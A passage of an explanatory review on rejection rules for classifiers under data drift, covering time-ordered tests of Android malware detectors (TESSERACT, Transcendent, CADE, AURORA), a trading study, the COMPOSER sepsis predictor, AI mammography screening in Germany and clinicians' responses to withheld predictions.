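Published F1 scores for malware detectors reached 0.99, but *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) found that many of them came from unrealistic tests. The usual method, cross-validation, mixes apps from all years before splitting them into training and test sets, so a detector can train on apps from 2016 and be tested on their close relatives from 2015. *TESSERACT* instead requires every training app to be older than every test app. The malicious and harmless apps in each test period must come from the same dates, or the detector may just learn to tell old apps from new ones. The share of malware in the test must also match its share in the wild, which the researchers put at about 10%.

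They applied these rules to 129,728 apps, training on those from 2014 and testing on those from the next two years. Drebin, a linear detector that uses features such as an app's permissions and web addresses, had an F1 of 0.91 in cross-validation but 0.58 when tested in time order. For MaMaDroid, which models how an app calls Android functions, F1 fell from 0.83 to 0.32. A neural network with Drebin's features did best over the two years, at 0.64, although Drebin was better in the first few months. An extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), adds that even retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time.

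### Scores that look for unfamiliar apps

Barbero and colleagues used the same time-ordered approach to test Transcendent, a rejection rule that can be added to an existing detector. It uses credibility, a score from conformal prediction that compares a new app with labelled apps of the class the detector chose.

The method first measures how unusual each app is for its class. With a linear detector like Drebin, an app counts as more unusual the closer it is to the boundary between malicious and harmless. Credibility is the share of labelled apps in the class that are at least as unusual as the new one. If the detector classifies an app as malicious, and 35 of 500 known malicious apps are at least as close to the boundary, the app's credibility is 0.07, so a threshold of 0.1 would reject it.

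Each class has its own threshold. The method tries random pairs of thresholds on labelled calibration data and keeps the pair that gives the highest F1 on accepted apps while rejecting less than 15% of all apps. Because this version of the score depends on distance from the boundary, it can give an unfamiliar app high credibility, as in the beetle example.

Barbero and colleagues trained Drebin, an Android malware detector, on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the following four years without retraining. Without rejection, F1 averaged between 0.44 and 0.48, depending on how they split the training data. With rejection, F1 on the accepted apps averaged between 0.76 and 0.95. Rejecting apps based on the detector's own probabilities instead gave only 0.39 to 0.53. Rejection also created more work than planned, because the calibrated rate implied about 20 rejected apps a day, but the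 average was 26 and rose over the years.

In two of the three variants, the rejected apps had an F1 of zero in every month. Barbero and colleagues conclude that the detector would have misclassified all of these apps, but this doesn't follow, because F1 is zero whenever the rejected set contains no correct detections of malware, even if the detector had correctly cleared many harmless apps. The result does show that the rule rejected malware the detector had missed without rejecting any it had correctly detected, an advantage that becomes important in later tests.

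CADE, which Yang, Guo and colleagues introduced in 2021, looks for apps that are far from everything familiar. A neural network turns each app into a point, and training pulls apps from the same group together. The groups are harmless apps and the known malware families. For each group $c$, the method records the centre, the median distance $m_c$ of training apps from that centre, and a typical deviation from the median, $\text{MAD}_c$. If a new app lies at distance $d_c$ from the centre, its uncertainty is

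$$U=\min_c\frac{|d_c-m_c|}{\text{MAD}_c}.$$

Suppose the apps in a group typically lie at a distance of 2 from the centre, with a deviation of 0.5. An app at a distance of 5 gets a value of 6 for this group, and its uncertainty is 6 if every other group gives a higher value. The method assumes that errors lie far from the centres, but malware that closely imitates a harmless app would lie at a typical distance from the harmless centre, so its uncertainty would be low.

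### Thirty months with monthly retraining

*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) tested both methods on more recent apps. Its evaluation framework, AURORA, simulates a detector in use. The current version of the study covers ten detectors and four Transcendent variants, with 16 confidence scores between them. Each detector trained on 67,953 labelled apps from 2021, then received 157,012 more, month by month, from January 2022 to December 2024.

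The first six months served only to set the first threshold, which left 30 months for evaluation. In each of them, the simulation had three steps:

1. Set a threshold that would have rejected an average of 400 apps a month over the previous six months. This requires only the old scores, not the labels.
2. Classify the new month's apps and reject those above the uncertainty threshold.
3. Label 400 of the month's least certain apps and retrain the detector.

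The threshold is therefore set to produce a chosen workload, not to keep errors below a limit. The simulation optimistically assumes that analysts label the 400 apps immediately and without mistakes.

F1 still fell for every detector, by 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points a month. DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses Drebin's features, lost 1.23 points a month. If the decline was steady, it lost about 36 points between the first month and the last.

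Thirteen of the 16 confidence scores also became worse at distinguishing wrong predictions from correct ones, as measured by failure AUROC (0.5 is chance). The table shows seven of the scores. The target rejection rate averaged 11.7% because the stream shrank, which made 400 apps a growing share of it.

| Detector and score | F1, all apps | Change in F1 on accepted apps | Failure AUROC, first → last six months | Rejection rate |
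|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin, highest probability | 38.5% | −7.4 points | 0.72 → 0.65 | 9.9% |
| DRMD, gap between class scores | 43.5% | +0.1 | 0.74 → 0.62 | 10.3% |
| HCC, highest probability | 39.1% | −13.3 | 0.64 → 0.65 | 10.2% |
| HCC, neighbour score | 39.1% | +4.1 | 0.62 → 0.48 | 16.2% |
| CADE, highest probability | 38.3% | −35.5 | 0.54 → 0.59 | 23.6% |
| CADE, distance to centres | 38.3% | +4.2 | 0.56 → 0.51 | 12.7% |
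| Transcendent on DeepDrebin, five-fold | 38.4% | +7.0 | 0.71 → 0.61 | 11.4% |

DRMD is a detector trained by reinforcement learning. HCC, like CADE, groups similar apps. Its neighbour score is high when the labels of the labelled apps nearest to a new app differ from the verdict on that app. By the last six months, this score was slightly worse than chance at identifying errors.

The 400 least certain apps contained 17% to 31% of a month's errors, depending on the score used, compared with 12% for a random choice. In a month with 3,400 apps and a typical error rate of 8.1%, a detector makes about 275 errors. If 30% of them, about 83, are among the 400 rejected apps, 192 errors remain among the 3,000 accepted apps, and the error rate falls from 8.1% to 6.4%. The rule in the base example rejected a larger share of its inputs, but it cut the error rate to a quarter of its original value.

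These weak scores may also help explain why monthly retraining didn't stop the decline. DeepDrebin uses the same score to choose which apps to label, so about 70% of its errors stay out of the labelled batch. The retraining data contain few of the confident mistakes that most need correcting.

Some scores were least reliable where their confidence was highest. DRMD had the best overall F1 but misclassified 13% of the apps in its most confident 1%. CADE's distance score misclassified 17% of the apps in its most confident 1%, and its selective risk stayed above 8.1% until the system accepted about 35% of apps. An operator who responded to drift by accepting only the most confident fifth of apps would have done worse than one who accepted everything. Herzog and colleagues found that errors clustered at ordinary distances from the centres, the opposite of what CADE assumes.

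### How rejection can lower both the error rate and F1

Rejection seems to improve DeepDrebin's results by one measure and worsen them by another. When the system accepts only the more confident half of each month's apps, the error rate is 4.6%, well below the typical 8.1%. But at the threshold for 400 rejections a month, F1 on accepted apps falls from 38.5% to 31.1%. The two results use different rejection rates, but a single rejection rate can also lower both error and F1.

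In a hypothetical month, the detector screens 1,000 apps, 100 of them malicious. Its F1 and error rate are close to those in the study, and it rejects the 100 apps it is least sure about.

| | All apps | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware detected | 25 | 12 | 13 |
| Malware missed | 75 | 22 | 53 |
| False alarms | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Harmless apps cleared | 895 | 64 | 831 |
| Error rate | 8.0% | 24.0% | 6.2% |
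| F1 | 38.5% | – | 31.7% |

The rejected apps have a 24% error rate, so removing them lowers the overall error rate. But the rule also removes 12 of the 25 correct detections (48%) and only 24 of the 80 errors (30%). F1 depends on the ratio of correct detections to errors, so it falls whenever rejection removes a larger share of the detections than of the errors. This can easily happen when there are few detections and most are near the decision threshold.

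A different score could reject 24 missed malicious apps and 76 correctly cleared harmless ones. The error rate among accepted apps would again be 6.2%, but all 25 detections would remain, and F1 would rise to 47.2%. The effect on F1 depends on whether a score marks malware verdicts or harmless verdicts as uncertain, which is also how Herzog and colleagues explain their results.

Across the study, rejection lowered F1 on accepted apps for nine of the 16 scores, but raised it by 6.0 to 7.0 points for all four Transcendent variants. The way Herzog and colleagues compute credibility may explain these gains. They count a labelled malicious app that the detector misses as more unusual than any that it detects. If the detector misses 30% of the labelled malware and raises false alarms on 1% of the harmless apps, a new app barely classified as malicious has a credibility of at least 0.30, while one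 barely classified as harmless may have a credibility near 0.01. The rule therefore rejects doubtful harmless verdicts long before doubtful detections.

The drop in F1 matters less if analysts review every rejected app correctly. In the invented month, an analyst would confirm the 12 rejected detections. The whole system would then catch 47 malicious apps with the first score and 49 with the second, compared with 25 without rejection. Both scores would leave 56 silent errors. The first score mostly wastes analysts' time on malware the detector already found. It does real harm if reviews take too long or if the system releases rejected apps by default. Neither measure reflects that a missed malicious app may be far worse than a false alarm.

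The HCC results show the conflict in reverse. Switching from the highest probability to the neighbour score left the verdicts unchanged. It reduced the share of errors among the 400 least certain apps from 27% to 17%, yet F1 on accepted apps rose from 26% to 43%. An operator who chose by F1 alone would pick the neighbour score, which is worse at finding errors.

### Rejection rates that miss their target

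Resetting the threshold every month didn't keep the workload at 400 apps. On average, 13 of the 16 scores rejected fewer apps than planned, and the other three rejected more. For 12 of the 13, the shortfall grew over time.

An average rejection rate can hide months in which the system rejects almost every app. CADE's highest-probability score rejected 23.6% of apps on average, twice the target. Herzog and colleagues ran each method five times, and in 31 of this method's 150 monthly results, the system accepted fewer than 20 apps. These near-total rejections account for most of the average, which leaves a rejection rate of about 4% in the other months. Many apps had identical scores, so a small change in the threshold could accept or reject a large group at once.

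Herzog and colleagues also tested a threshold that they set once, on the first six months of 2022, and never changed. A reviewer pointed out that an earlier version of their paper described one threshold rule while its code used another. The current version compares the rules on the same predictions.

| Detector and score | Fixed threshold: rejected per month / change in F1 | Monthly reset: rejected per month / change in F1 |
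|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin, highest probability | 104 / −2.4 points | 333 / −7.4 points |
| Random forest, class probability | 415 / −13.3 | 396 / −13.0 |
| HCC, neighbour score | 1,159 / +14.6 | 570 / +4.1 |
| Transcendent on DeepDrebin, five-fold | 288 / +5.8 | 397 / +7.0 |

The number of new apps fell from about 5,600 a month to 1,700 during the test. That drop alone would have reduced rejections under a fixed threshold to about 300 a month. DeepDrebin rejected only 104, so its confidence must have risen relative to the old threshold even as its F1 fell. This is a real-data example of the rising scores described earlier. The cause could be the drift or the monthly retraining, which also changes the scores.

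With a fixed threshold, HCC's neighbour score moved the other way and rejected 38% of the stream, which explains much of its large gain in F1. When the monthly reset halved the number of rejections, most of the gain disappeared. Reporting only the quality of accepted answers would have made this score look like the best of the 16.

The monthly reset brought workloads closer to the target. The typical monthly deviation, as a median over all scores, fell from 257 apps to 148. The reset did not control errors, which would require labels. Methods with formal guarantees on a shifting data stream need further assumptions or feedback.

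### Datasets where performance held up

The decline isn't universal. Herzog and colleagues ran five of the methods on three older datasets, including the apps Barbero and colleagues used. The table gives DeepDrebin's results with 400 new labels a month.

| Dataset (months evaluated) | F1 | Trend in F1, points per month | Change in F1 on accepted apps | Errors among the 400 least certain (random choice) | Failure AUROC, first → last six months |
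|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent apps, 2022–2024 (30) | 38.5% | −1.23 | −7.4 points | 30% (12%) | 0.72 → 0.65 |
| Barbero and colleagues' apps (35) | 89.9% | 0.00 | +4.5 | 61% (15%) | 0.88 → 0.72 |
| APIGraph (65) | 92.8% | +0.08 | +3.3 | 71% (12%) | 0.86 → 0.90 |
| AndroZoo selection (17) | 69.7% | +1.87 | +11.0 | 64% (37%) | 0.78 → 0.75 |

On APIGraph, which covers 2013 to 2018, rejection worked well for more than five years. The 400 least certain apps each month contained 71% of DeepDrebin's errors, and the uncertainty score became slightly better at identifying errors over time. The number of labels can't explain why the results differed on the recent apps, since 400 apps were about 12% of a typical month in both datasets. In the AndroZoo selection, 400 apps were 37% of a typical month, which made both retraining and rejection easier.

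It's unclear why the recent apps are so much harder. The dataset of recent apps follows stricter rules: it uses market publication dates and takes malicious and harmless apps from a single market. The older datasets may contain shortcuts that make detection look easier than it is. Malware may also have changed faster in recent years. Herzog and colleagues used different training procedures on the older data, which makes the causes harder to separate.

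A detector's confidence score can get worse at separating correct predictions from errors even while its F1 holds steady or rises. On Barbero and colleagues' apps, DeepDrebin's F1 stayed level while its failure AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.72. On the AndroZoo selection with 50 labels a month, F1 rose by 1.8 points a month while failure AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.46, which is below chance. An operator who watched only F1 in that second case would have seen steady improvement and missed the decline.

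Rejection can make even a strong detector perform worse. With 400 labels a month, HCC had the highest F1 on the AndroZoo selection, at 84.5%. When the neighbour score was used to reject apps, F1 on the accepted apps fell to 51.2%, and the highest-probability score did almost as badly.

Transcendent's gains were more consistent. In an average month, all four variants improved F1 on accepted apps in every dataset and with every number of labels tested. But on the recent apps, their F1 fell about as fast as that of the detectors they were built on, and their failure AUROC fell faster.

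### Beyond Android malware

Barbero and colleagues also tested Transcendent on other kinds of files. In a 2017 collection of Windows programs, unfamiliar malware surged in the sixth month. Thresholds on credibility rejected more programs without additional errors among those accepted, while thresholds on plain probabilities did not handle the surge. PDF files collected over a few weeks in 2012 drifted much less, and plain probabilities worked far better on them than on Android apps. A simple score may therefore be enough while the data drifts little, but its performance during that period is a poor guide to how it will perform later.

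Financial markets provide a time-ordered test with a different kind of drift. *Trading via Selective Classification* (Chalkidis and Savani, 2021) used classifiers to predict whether the prices of five metals would rise or fall in the next half hour. Using data from February 2011 to May 2019, Chalkidis and Savani retrained the classifiers on a growing history and tested them on successive six-month periods. They set the rejection rule using Selection with Guaranteed Risk, and a rejection meant making no trade.

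The selective classifiers were more accurate than the ones that always made a prediction, and their trades gave better returns for the risk taken. Several remained profitable after allowing for slightly worse trading prices than expected. These gains don't establish that the promised error limit held, since market prices are not independent draws from one distribution.

Trading is also an easier setting for rejection than malware detection. The correct answer arrives within half an hour, so new training data costs almost nothing. A rejected prediction needs no analyst and results only in a missed opportunity. Retraining before each test period also makes the result weaker evidence about a rule that stays in use for years.

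The conflict between error rate and F1 in the malware results is arithmetic and can occur wherever the important class is rare, such as fraud among payments or threats among online messages. Medical screening tests can have the same problem, although doctors' decisions also change clinical data streams. The speed of the decline is much less transferable. Herzog and colleagues caution that their findings cover only Android malware described by Drebin's features, and even there the results differ on the older datasets.

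In content moderation, confident mistakes could build up as they do in malware detection, because people can change their wording to evade a filter just as malware authors change their code. Most borrowers have less reason or ability to imitate a low-risk applicant, but a lender's labels arrive too late for monthly retraining on recent loans. A credit model could therefore drift more slowly than a malware detector but go uncorrected for longer.

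## What happens when predictions and rejections reach clinicians?

The malware simulation assumed that analysts label every rejected app immediately and without mistakes. Clinicians have less time and are often wrong, and a model's answer, or the lack of one, can change what they decide. Patients had better outcomes with two live systems that answer only some cases, but neither study separates the effect of rejection from the other changes. In an experiment with written cases, clinicians who knew that a model had withheld its answer left more conditions untreated than they did without a model.

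### A sepsis predictor that rejects unfamiliar patients

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals run software that checks patients' records for signs of it. Few patients have sepsis at any given hour, so most alarms are false, and staff who get too many false alarms start to ignore the alarms.

*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a predictor designed to reduce false alarms. Every hour, it uses 40 variables, such as temperature, white blood cell count and age, to compute each patient's risk of sepsis 4 to 48 hours before clinicians first suspect it. Before it gives a score, it tests whether the patient resembles those in its training data. If not, it marks that hour as "indeterminate" and gives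 no score. Hendrickx and colleagues call this kind of abstention novelty rejection in their survey.

The test has four steps:

1. The model shrinks each measurement towards the average according to its age. A value measured $\delta$ hours ago gets the weight $2\left(1-\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha^2\delta/24}}\right)$, where training sets $\alpha$ for each variable. A fresh value has a weight of 1, and with $\alpha=1$ a day-old value has a weight of 0.54. A small network then condenses everything into a list of 40 numbers, $H$.
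2. The model compares $H$ with two "trust sets" of $M$ past patient-hours each, one septic and one non-septic. For every member $i$ of a set, and for the new patient, it adds up the cosine similarities to all the others and reverses the sign:
$$\eta_i=-\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{H_i\cdot H_j}{\lVert H_i\rVert\,\lVert H_j\rVert}.$$
A higher $\eta$ means a stranger case.
3. For each trust set, the p-value is the share of members at least as strange as the new patient, like Transcendent's credibility score.
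4. The model accepts the patient if either p-value is above 0.05.

Suppose each trust set has 1,000 members. If 30 septic members and 80 non-septic members are at least as strange as the new patient, the p-values are 0.03 and 0.08. The model accepts the patient because of the second value.

If the trust sets were random samples of past patients, the test would reject at most about 5% of new patients from the same distribution. Shashikumar and colleagues instead chose examples with few missing values and small prediction errors. They set the cutoffs for these criteria using a score that penalises missed sepsis more than false alarms. The test therefore rejects far more than 5% of patients, and conformal prediction theory doesn't determine how many.

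The test also misses some changes. Cosine similarity depends only on the direction of $H$, so a patient whose 40 numbers are all ten times larger looks just as familiar. The test also can't detect a pure concept shift, such as a new treatment that halves the chance that patients with familiar readings develop sepsis.

### Later patients and another hospital

Shashikumar and colleagues trained COMPOSER on records from UC San Diego. To test it over time, they trained it on data up to March 2019 and tested it on patients admitted there from August 2019 to February 2020. They also tested it on patients from Emory University Hospital. They set the alarm threshold on the San Diego training data to catch 80% of septic hours, meaning hours shortly before sepsis began.

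| Patients | AUC | Septic hours caught | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, San Diego, original period | 0.953 | 80.1% | 38.0% |
| Intensive care, San Diego, later | 0.952 | 79.3% | 35.5% |
| Intensive care, Emory | 0.925 | 78.9% | 24.3% |
| Emergency, San Diego, original period | 0.945 | 78.1% | 20.1% |
| Emergency, San Diego, later | 0.940 | 80.0% | 20.8% |
| Emergency, Emory | 0.938 | 70.5% | 13.4% |

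The alarm threshold continued to work well over time in San Diego, but the later patients arrived at most eleven months after the training data ended, and the test stopped just before the COVID-19 pandemic changed hospital care. Performance suffered more from the change of hospital. In Emory's emergency department, the share of septic hours the system caught was nearly ten percentage points lower than intended. A smaller share of alarms were correct at Emory, partly because sepsis was rarer there.

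The rejection rate differed between units and between septic and non-septic hours. The ranges below cover the three groups of patients in each unit.

| Unit | Non-septic hours rejected | Septic hours rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 24.6–27.8% | 12.4–13.9% |
| Emergency | 13.6–16.1% | 6.5–9.9% |

These rates are much steadier than those of the malware detectors, most of which drifted from their targets. But a steady rejection rate doesn't prove safety. The model missed more sepsis in Emory's emergency department, yet the rates there were within the same narrow ranges, so the novelty test gave little sign of the problem.

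COMPOSER raised far fewer false alarms than most of the systems it was compared with. At Emory, it raised 85.5% fewer in intensive care and 77.9% fewer in the emergency department than a plain neural network with the same number of inputs. In San Diego's intensive care units, it raised 78% fewer than the alert that Epic, a maker of hospital record software, sold at the time. But in San Diego's emergency department, the two systems had nearly the same rate, 0.047 and 0.05 false alarms per patient-hour, and Epic's alarms were right more often (35.9% against 20.8%).

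Rejection probably explains only part of the reduction in false alarms. Over 1,000 patient-hours in Emory's intensive care units, the plain network raised 296 false alarms and COMPOSER raised 43, a difference of 253. COMPOSER rejected at most about 270 non-septic hours per 1,000, so rejection could account for the whole difference only if nearly all of those hours would otherwise have produced a false alarm. If they were no more likely than other hours to produce one, rejecting them would have prevented about 80. The rest would have to come from other differences between the models, such as how COMPOSER treats old measurements.

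### Five months in two emergency departments

Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, followed COMPOSER in live use at two San Diego emergency departments. From 7 December 2022, nurses saw an alert when they opened the chart of a patient whose score was above the threshold. They could reply that they suspected no infection, that treatment was under way, or that they would notify a doctor immediately. They chose the last reply for more than half of the alerts. Nurses received about 235 alerts a month in total, fewer than two each.

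The system raised no alert for either indeterminate or low-risk patients. Rejection can therefore only suppress alarms, both false and true. It doesn't prompt anyone to check the patient, so ordinary care is the only fallback. Shashikumar and colleagues had acknowledged in 2021 that it wasn't obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from a low-risk one.

The study covers 6,217 adults with sepsis, 5,065 before the launch and 1,152 in the five months after it. In the later group, 9.5% died in hospital. Boussina and colleagues estimated that 11.4% would have died without COMPOSER (95% interval 9.8% to 13.0%), a difference of 22 deaths. Staff also completed the recommended set of tests and treatments for 53.4% of these patients, compared with an expected 48.4%.

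The estimated fall in mortality depends heavily on the expected figure. Mortality was 10.3% before the launch and fell by only 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance with 1,152 patients. The other 1.1 points come from a statistical model that predicted mortality would rise. Some rise is plausible, because the five months were mostly winter, when patients with sepsis tend to do worse. But the study had no hospital without COMPOSER over the same months to check the prediction against.

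Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals, which serves many patients with little access to other care. The other is a specialist referral centre. Kwong, Nickel and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, suggest that its patients may have had other illnesses that made early treatment less effective. They also point out that staff may have worked differently because they knew they were being observed, and that this effect may fade. The hospitals had spent six months preparing, including training sessions for nurses, which could have improved sepsis care by itself.

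Even if COMPOSER caused the whole improvement, the study can't show how much rejection contributed, because no group of patients had the same predictor without the conformal test. Five months is also too short to test long-term drift. In the four clinical systems that Kopanitsa studied, calibration was worse after the first six months than during them. Boussina and colleagues did check performance every two weeks, and it never fell far enough to trigger their retraining plan.

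The team does not appear to have published patient outcomes after April 2023, but it has published later accuracy figures. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) reports that COMPOSER detected 72.9% of sepsis cases in a sample from late 2023 and 70.8% in one from May and June 2024. About a quarter of its alarms were correct in each sample. These figures show no sharp decline, but they are hard to compare with the earlier ones because the samples contained about twice the usual share of septic patients.

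The 2025 study also tried a different fallback for uncertain cases. When the risk score fell between 0.5 and 0.75, a language model searched the patient's notes for symptoms of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it. The system then raised an alarm only if sepsis was among the five likeliest explanations and the notes suggested a bacterial infection. In the 2024 sample, the share of correct alarms rose from 25.1% to 58.2%, and the system still caught 70.8% of sepsis cases. A second system can therefore handle some uncertain cases, although the study measured accuracy and not survival.

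### Counting patients or counting predictions

A hospital predictor may score the same patient hundreds of times, so its error rate depends on what counts as one case. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters for the second version of Epic's sepsis model, which updates its score every 15 minutes and has no novelty test. The researchers ran the model on 31,951 hospital stays near Boston in 2024 without showing the scores to clinicians.

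| How Tuttle and colleagues counted | AUC | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| One score per hospital stay | 0.86 | 14.5% |
| Predictions throughout the stay | 0.62 | 4% |
| Predictions, with alerts muted for eight hours after each alert | 0.53 | – |

The first method uses a septic patient's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, and a non-septic patient's highest score over the whole stay. It therefore discards any false alarm that a septic patient set off days earlier. Patients without sepsis also had shorter stays, a median of 4.7 hours compared with 6.8 days, which gave them fewer chances to set off an alarm. Nurses could not use this method at the bedside, because they would need to know in advance when sepsis would begin.

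The second method moves through the stay hour by hour and checks whether sepsis follows within the next eight hours. By this count, there were 24 false alerts for every true one, instead of 6. Muting alerts made the results worse because an early false alert can mute the system just before the patient develops sepsis. COMPOSER also muted its live alerts for 8 or 12 hours after a nurse responded.

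The gap between per-stay and per-prediction AUC isn't always so large. Tuttle and colleagues cite a study of the same Epic model in four hospital systems, where AUC was 0.82–0.92 per stay and 0.75–0.85 per prediction. That study looked for sepsis within 12 hours instead of eight.

Counting hours rather than patients can also make a rejection rule look more dangerous. COMPOSER rejected about one in eight septic hours in intensive care, but in the median group of patients, only 1.1% of those with sepsis had all their septic hours rejected. Nearly everyone with sepsis therefore got a score at some point before it began.

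A low limit on errors per prediction can also leave many patients with at least one error. Suppose 2% of hourly predictions are false alarms, and that these occur independently. A patient who stays 48 hours then has a $1-0.98^{48}\approx 62\%$ chance of at least one false alarm. In practice, errors cluster in the same patients, so the true chance would be lower. But clustering also undermines the guarantees of Selection with Guaranteed Risk and *Learn then Test*, which assume independent examples. COMPOSER's later intensive-care test has 171,242 hours from only 3,596 patients, so a bound that treats the hours as independent would be too optimistic.

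### Breast screening with labels only on confident cases

German breast screening provides a larger live test of a system that answers only when it is confident. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram, and if either sees something suspicious, a group discusses whether to call the woman back. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied a commercial system, Vara MG, among 461,818 women screened at 12 sites from July 2021 to February 2023.

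The system tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal and 1.5% as highly suspicious, and left the other 42% unlabeled. A radiologist saw the suspicious label only after judging the examination unsuspicious, so the label could not influence the first reading. The developers had set the thresholds on older data to tag 60% as normal and 1.5% as suspicious, so coverage stayed close to its target. But they updated the models three times during the study, so the study is weak evidence about an unchanged model.

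After statistical adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women when at least one radiologist used the system and 5.7 when none did, a relative increase of 17.6% (95% interval, 5.7% to 30.8%). The unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0. The adjustment was necessary because radiologists chose when to use the system, and some used it mainly for examinations already tagged as normal, which contain few cancers. The share of women called back was about the same with and without the system.

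Radiologists found 204 cancers after a "suspicious" label led them to reconsider a case. Among the women whose radiologists used the system, 20 had cancer despite a "normal" label, and the radiologists found these cancers because they still read every image. They spent less time on images labelled "normal", a median of 16 seconds compared with 30 seconds for unlabelled ones.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without the system, and radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer examinations to read. The calculation includes only cancers found by screening, not those that appear between screening rounds, whose number will be known only after two to three years of follow-up.

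Norwegian data indicate how many errors a count of known cancers may leave out. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* covers 2004 to 2021. The 70% of examinations that the system scored as safest included 107 cancers that radiologists had found at screening and 625 that appeared between screening rounds. Labelling these examinations normal would give an error rate of 0.15 per 1,000 if we count only the first group and 1.03 per 1,000 if we count both. In Germany, the 45 known cancers among all the normal-tagged examinations give a rate of 0.17 per 1,000, close to the lower Norwegian rate.

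Not all of the 625 cancers are avoidable errors. Some may not have been visible at screening, and the Norwegian radiologists hadn't found any of the 625 either. Leaving the safest examinations unread would have missed at most the other 107, or 1.8% of the cancers found at screening. But an operator who wants to know the selective risk has to wait until both groups of cancers are diagnosed.

### How clinicians respond to a withheld prediction

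Estimates of how well people and selective models work together usually assume that when the model rejects a case, the person decides as if there were no model. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states.

The clinicians read cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of them or none, and each condition has its own treatment. Every clinician judged three cases without a model and then six with one. In half of those six, the model was wrong about at least one condition. One group of clinicians saw all of the model's predictions. For the other group, the system withheld the wrong predictions, displayed a message that the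 model "defers to you", and still showed the other predictions.

The results below cover only the conditions for which the system withheld its prediction, or would have done so.

| | No model | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

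Withholding wrong predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to its original level, but it didn't reduce missed treatments. Of every 100 conditions that needed treatment, such as pneumonia that needed antibiotics, clinicians left 11 more untreated than they did without a model.

Clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition. Everyone in that group had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this, but some may have forgotten. The conditions that the model labeled may also have come to mind more easily. Among clinicians who had never used decision-support software at work, the share of treatments missed was 13 percentage points higher than without a model, compared with 2 points higher among those who had. The experienced group also included more physicians, so experience with the software may not explain the difference.

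The cases without a model always came first in the experiment, so tiredness or case order could explain part of the rise in missed treatments, which was almost the same in both groups. Jabbour and colleagues compared each group only with the cases without a model, so it's uncertain whether withholding really improved accuracy from 50% to 55%. Clinicians may also be more careful with real patients than in a 20-minute online survey.

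The system used the correct diagnoses to select which predictions to withhold, and only about a tenth of the withheld predictions were right. No real confidence score separates wrong predictions from right ones so well, especially after a shift. The experiment therefore tests how people respond to rejection under nearly ideal conditions. A real rule would also show some wrong predictions, and seeing wrong predictions reduced accuracy by 12 points.

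### The error rate of the whole system

Patients are also harmed by mistakes on the rejected cases, which selective risk leaves out. If the system accepts a share $\phi$ of cases with selective risk $R$, and reviewers get a share $h$ of the rejected cases wrong, the total error rate is

$$E=\phi R+(1-\phi)h.$$

Suppose the system rejects 4,000 of 10,000 cases, reviewers err on 25% of those, and the model errs on 2.5% of the cases it accepts. The reviewers make 1,000 errors and the model makes 150, so the whole system errs on 11.5% of cases. A 25% error rate isn't unusually high for difficult cases. Without a model, the clinicians in the experiment got 38% of treatment decisions wrong on conditions that the model also tended to get wrong.

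| Stream of 10,000 cases | Rejected | Model's errors | Reviewers' errors | Total error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base example, reviewers err on 25% | 2,000 | 200 | 500 | 7.0% |
| Twice as many rejections | 4,000 | 150 | 1,000 | 11.5% |
| The same, reviewers err on 32% | 4,000 | 150 | 1,280 | 14.3% |

If drift moves a system from the first row to the second, selective risk stays at 2.5% and the operator still meets the promised limit, but the total error rate rises by more than half. The third row also includes the seven-percentage-point drop in clinicians' accuracy when the model withheld its prediction. Reviewers now have twice as many cases, and the heavier workload could raise $h$ further.

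Rejection still helps if reviewers make fewer errors on the rejected cases than the model would have. In the base example, the model was wrong on 800 of the 2,000 rejected cases, or 40%, so reviewers who err on 25% prevent 300 errors. But if the model would have been wrong on only 15% of the 4,000 rejected cases in the second row, letting it answer every case would have given a total error rate of 7.5% instead of 11.5%. A novelty test can readily reject cases like these, which are unfamiliar but easy for the model.

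Raising the threshold after a drift can therefore increase the total error rate. Suppose the operator in the second row rejects another 1,000 cases, 60 of which the model got wrong. Selective risk falls from 2.5% to 1.8%. But the reviewers make 250 errors on those cases, and the total error rate rises from 11.5% to 13.4%.

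## Can the rejection rule be kept valid while the stream moves?

Raising the threshold by guesswork can increase the total error rate, so an operator needs a way to calculate the right threshold as the data change. Several methods do this with guarantees that hold under some kinds of drift. The methods with the strongest guarantees are the least suited to a review queue, because they need the correct answers for inputs the system has already accepted.

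### Reweighting old labels

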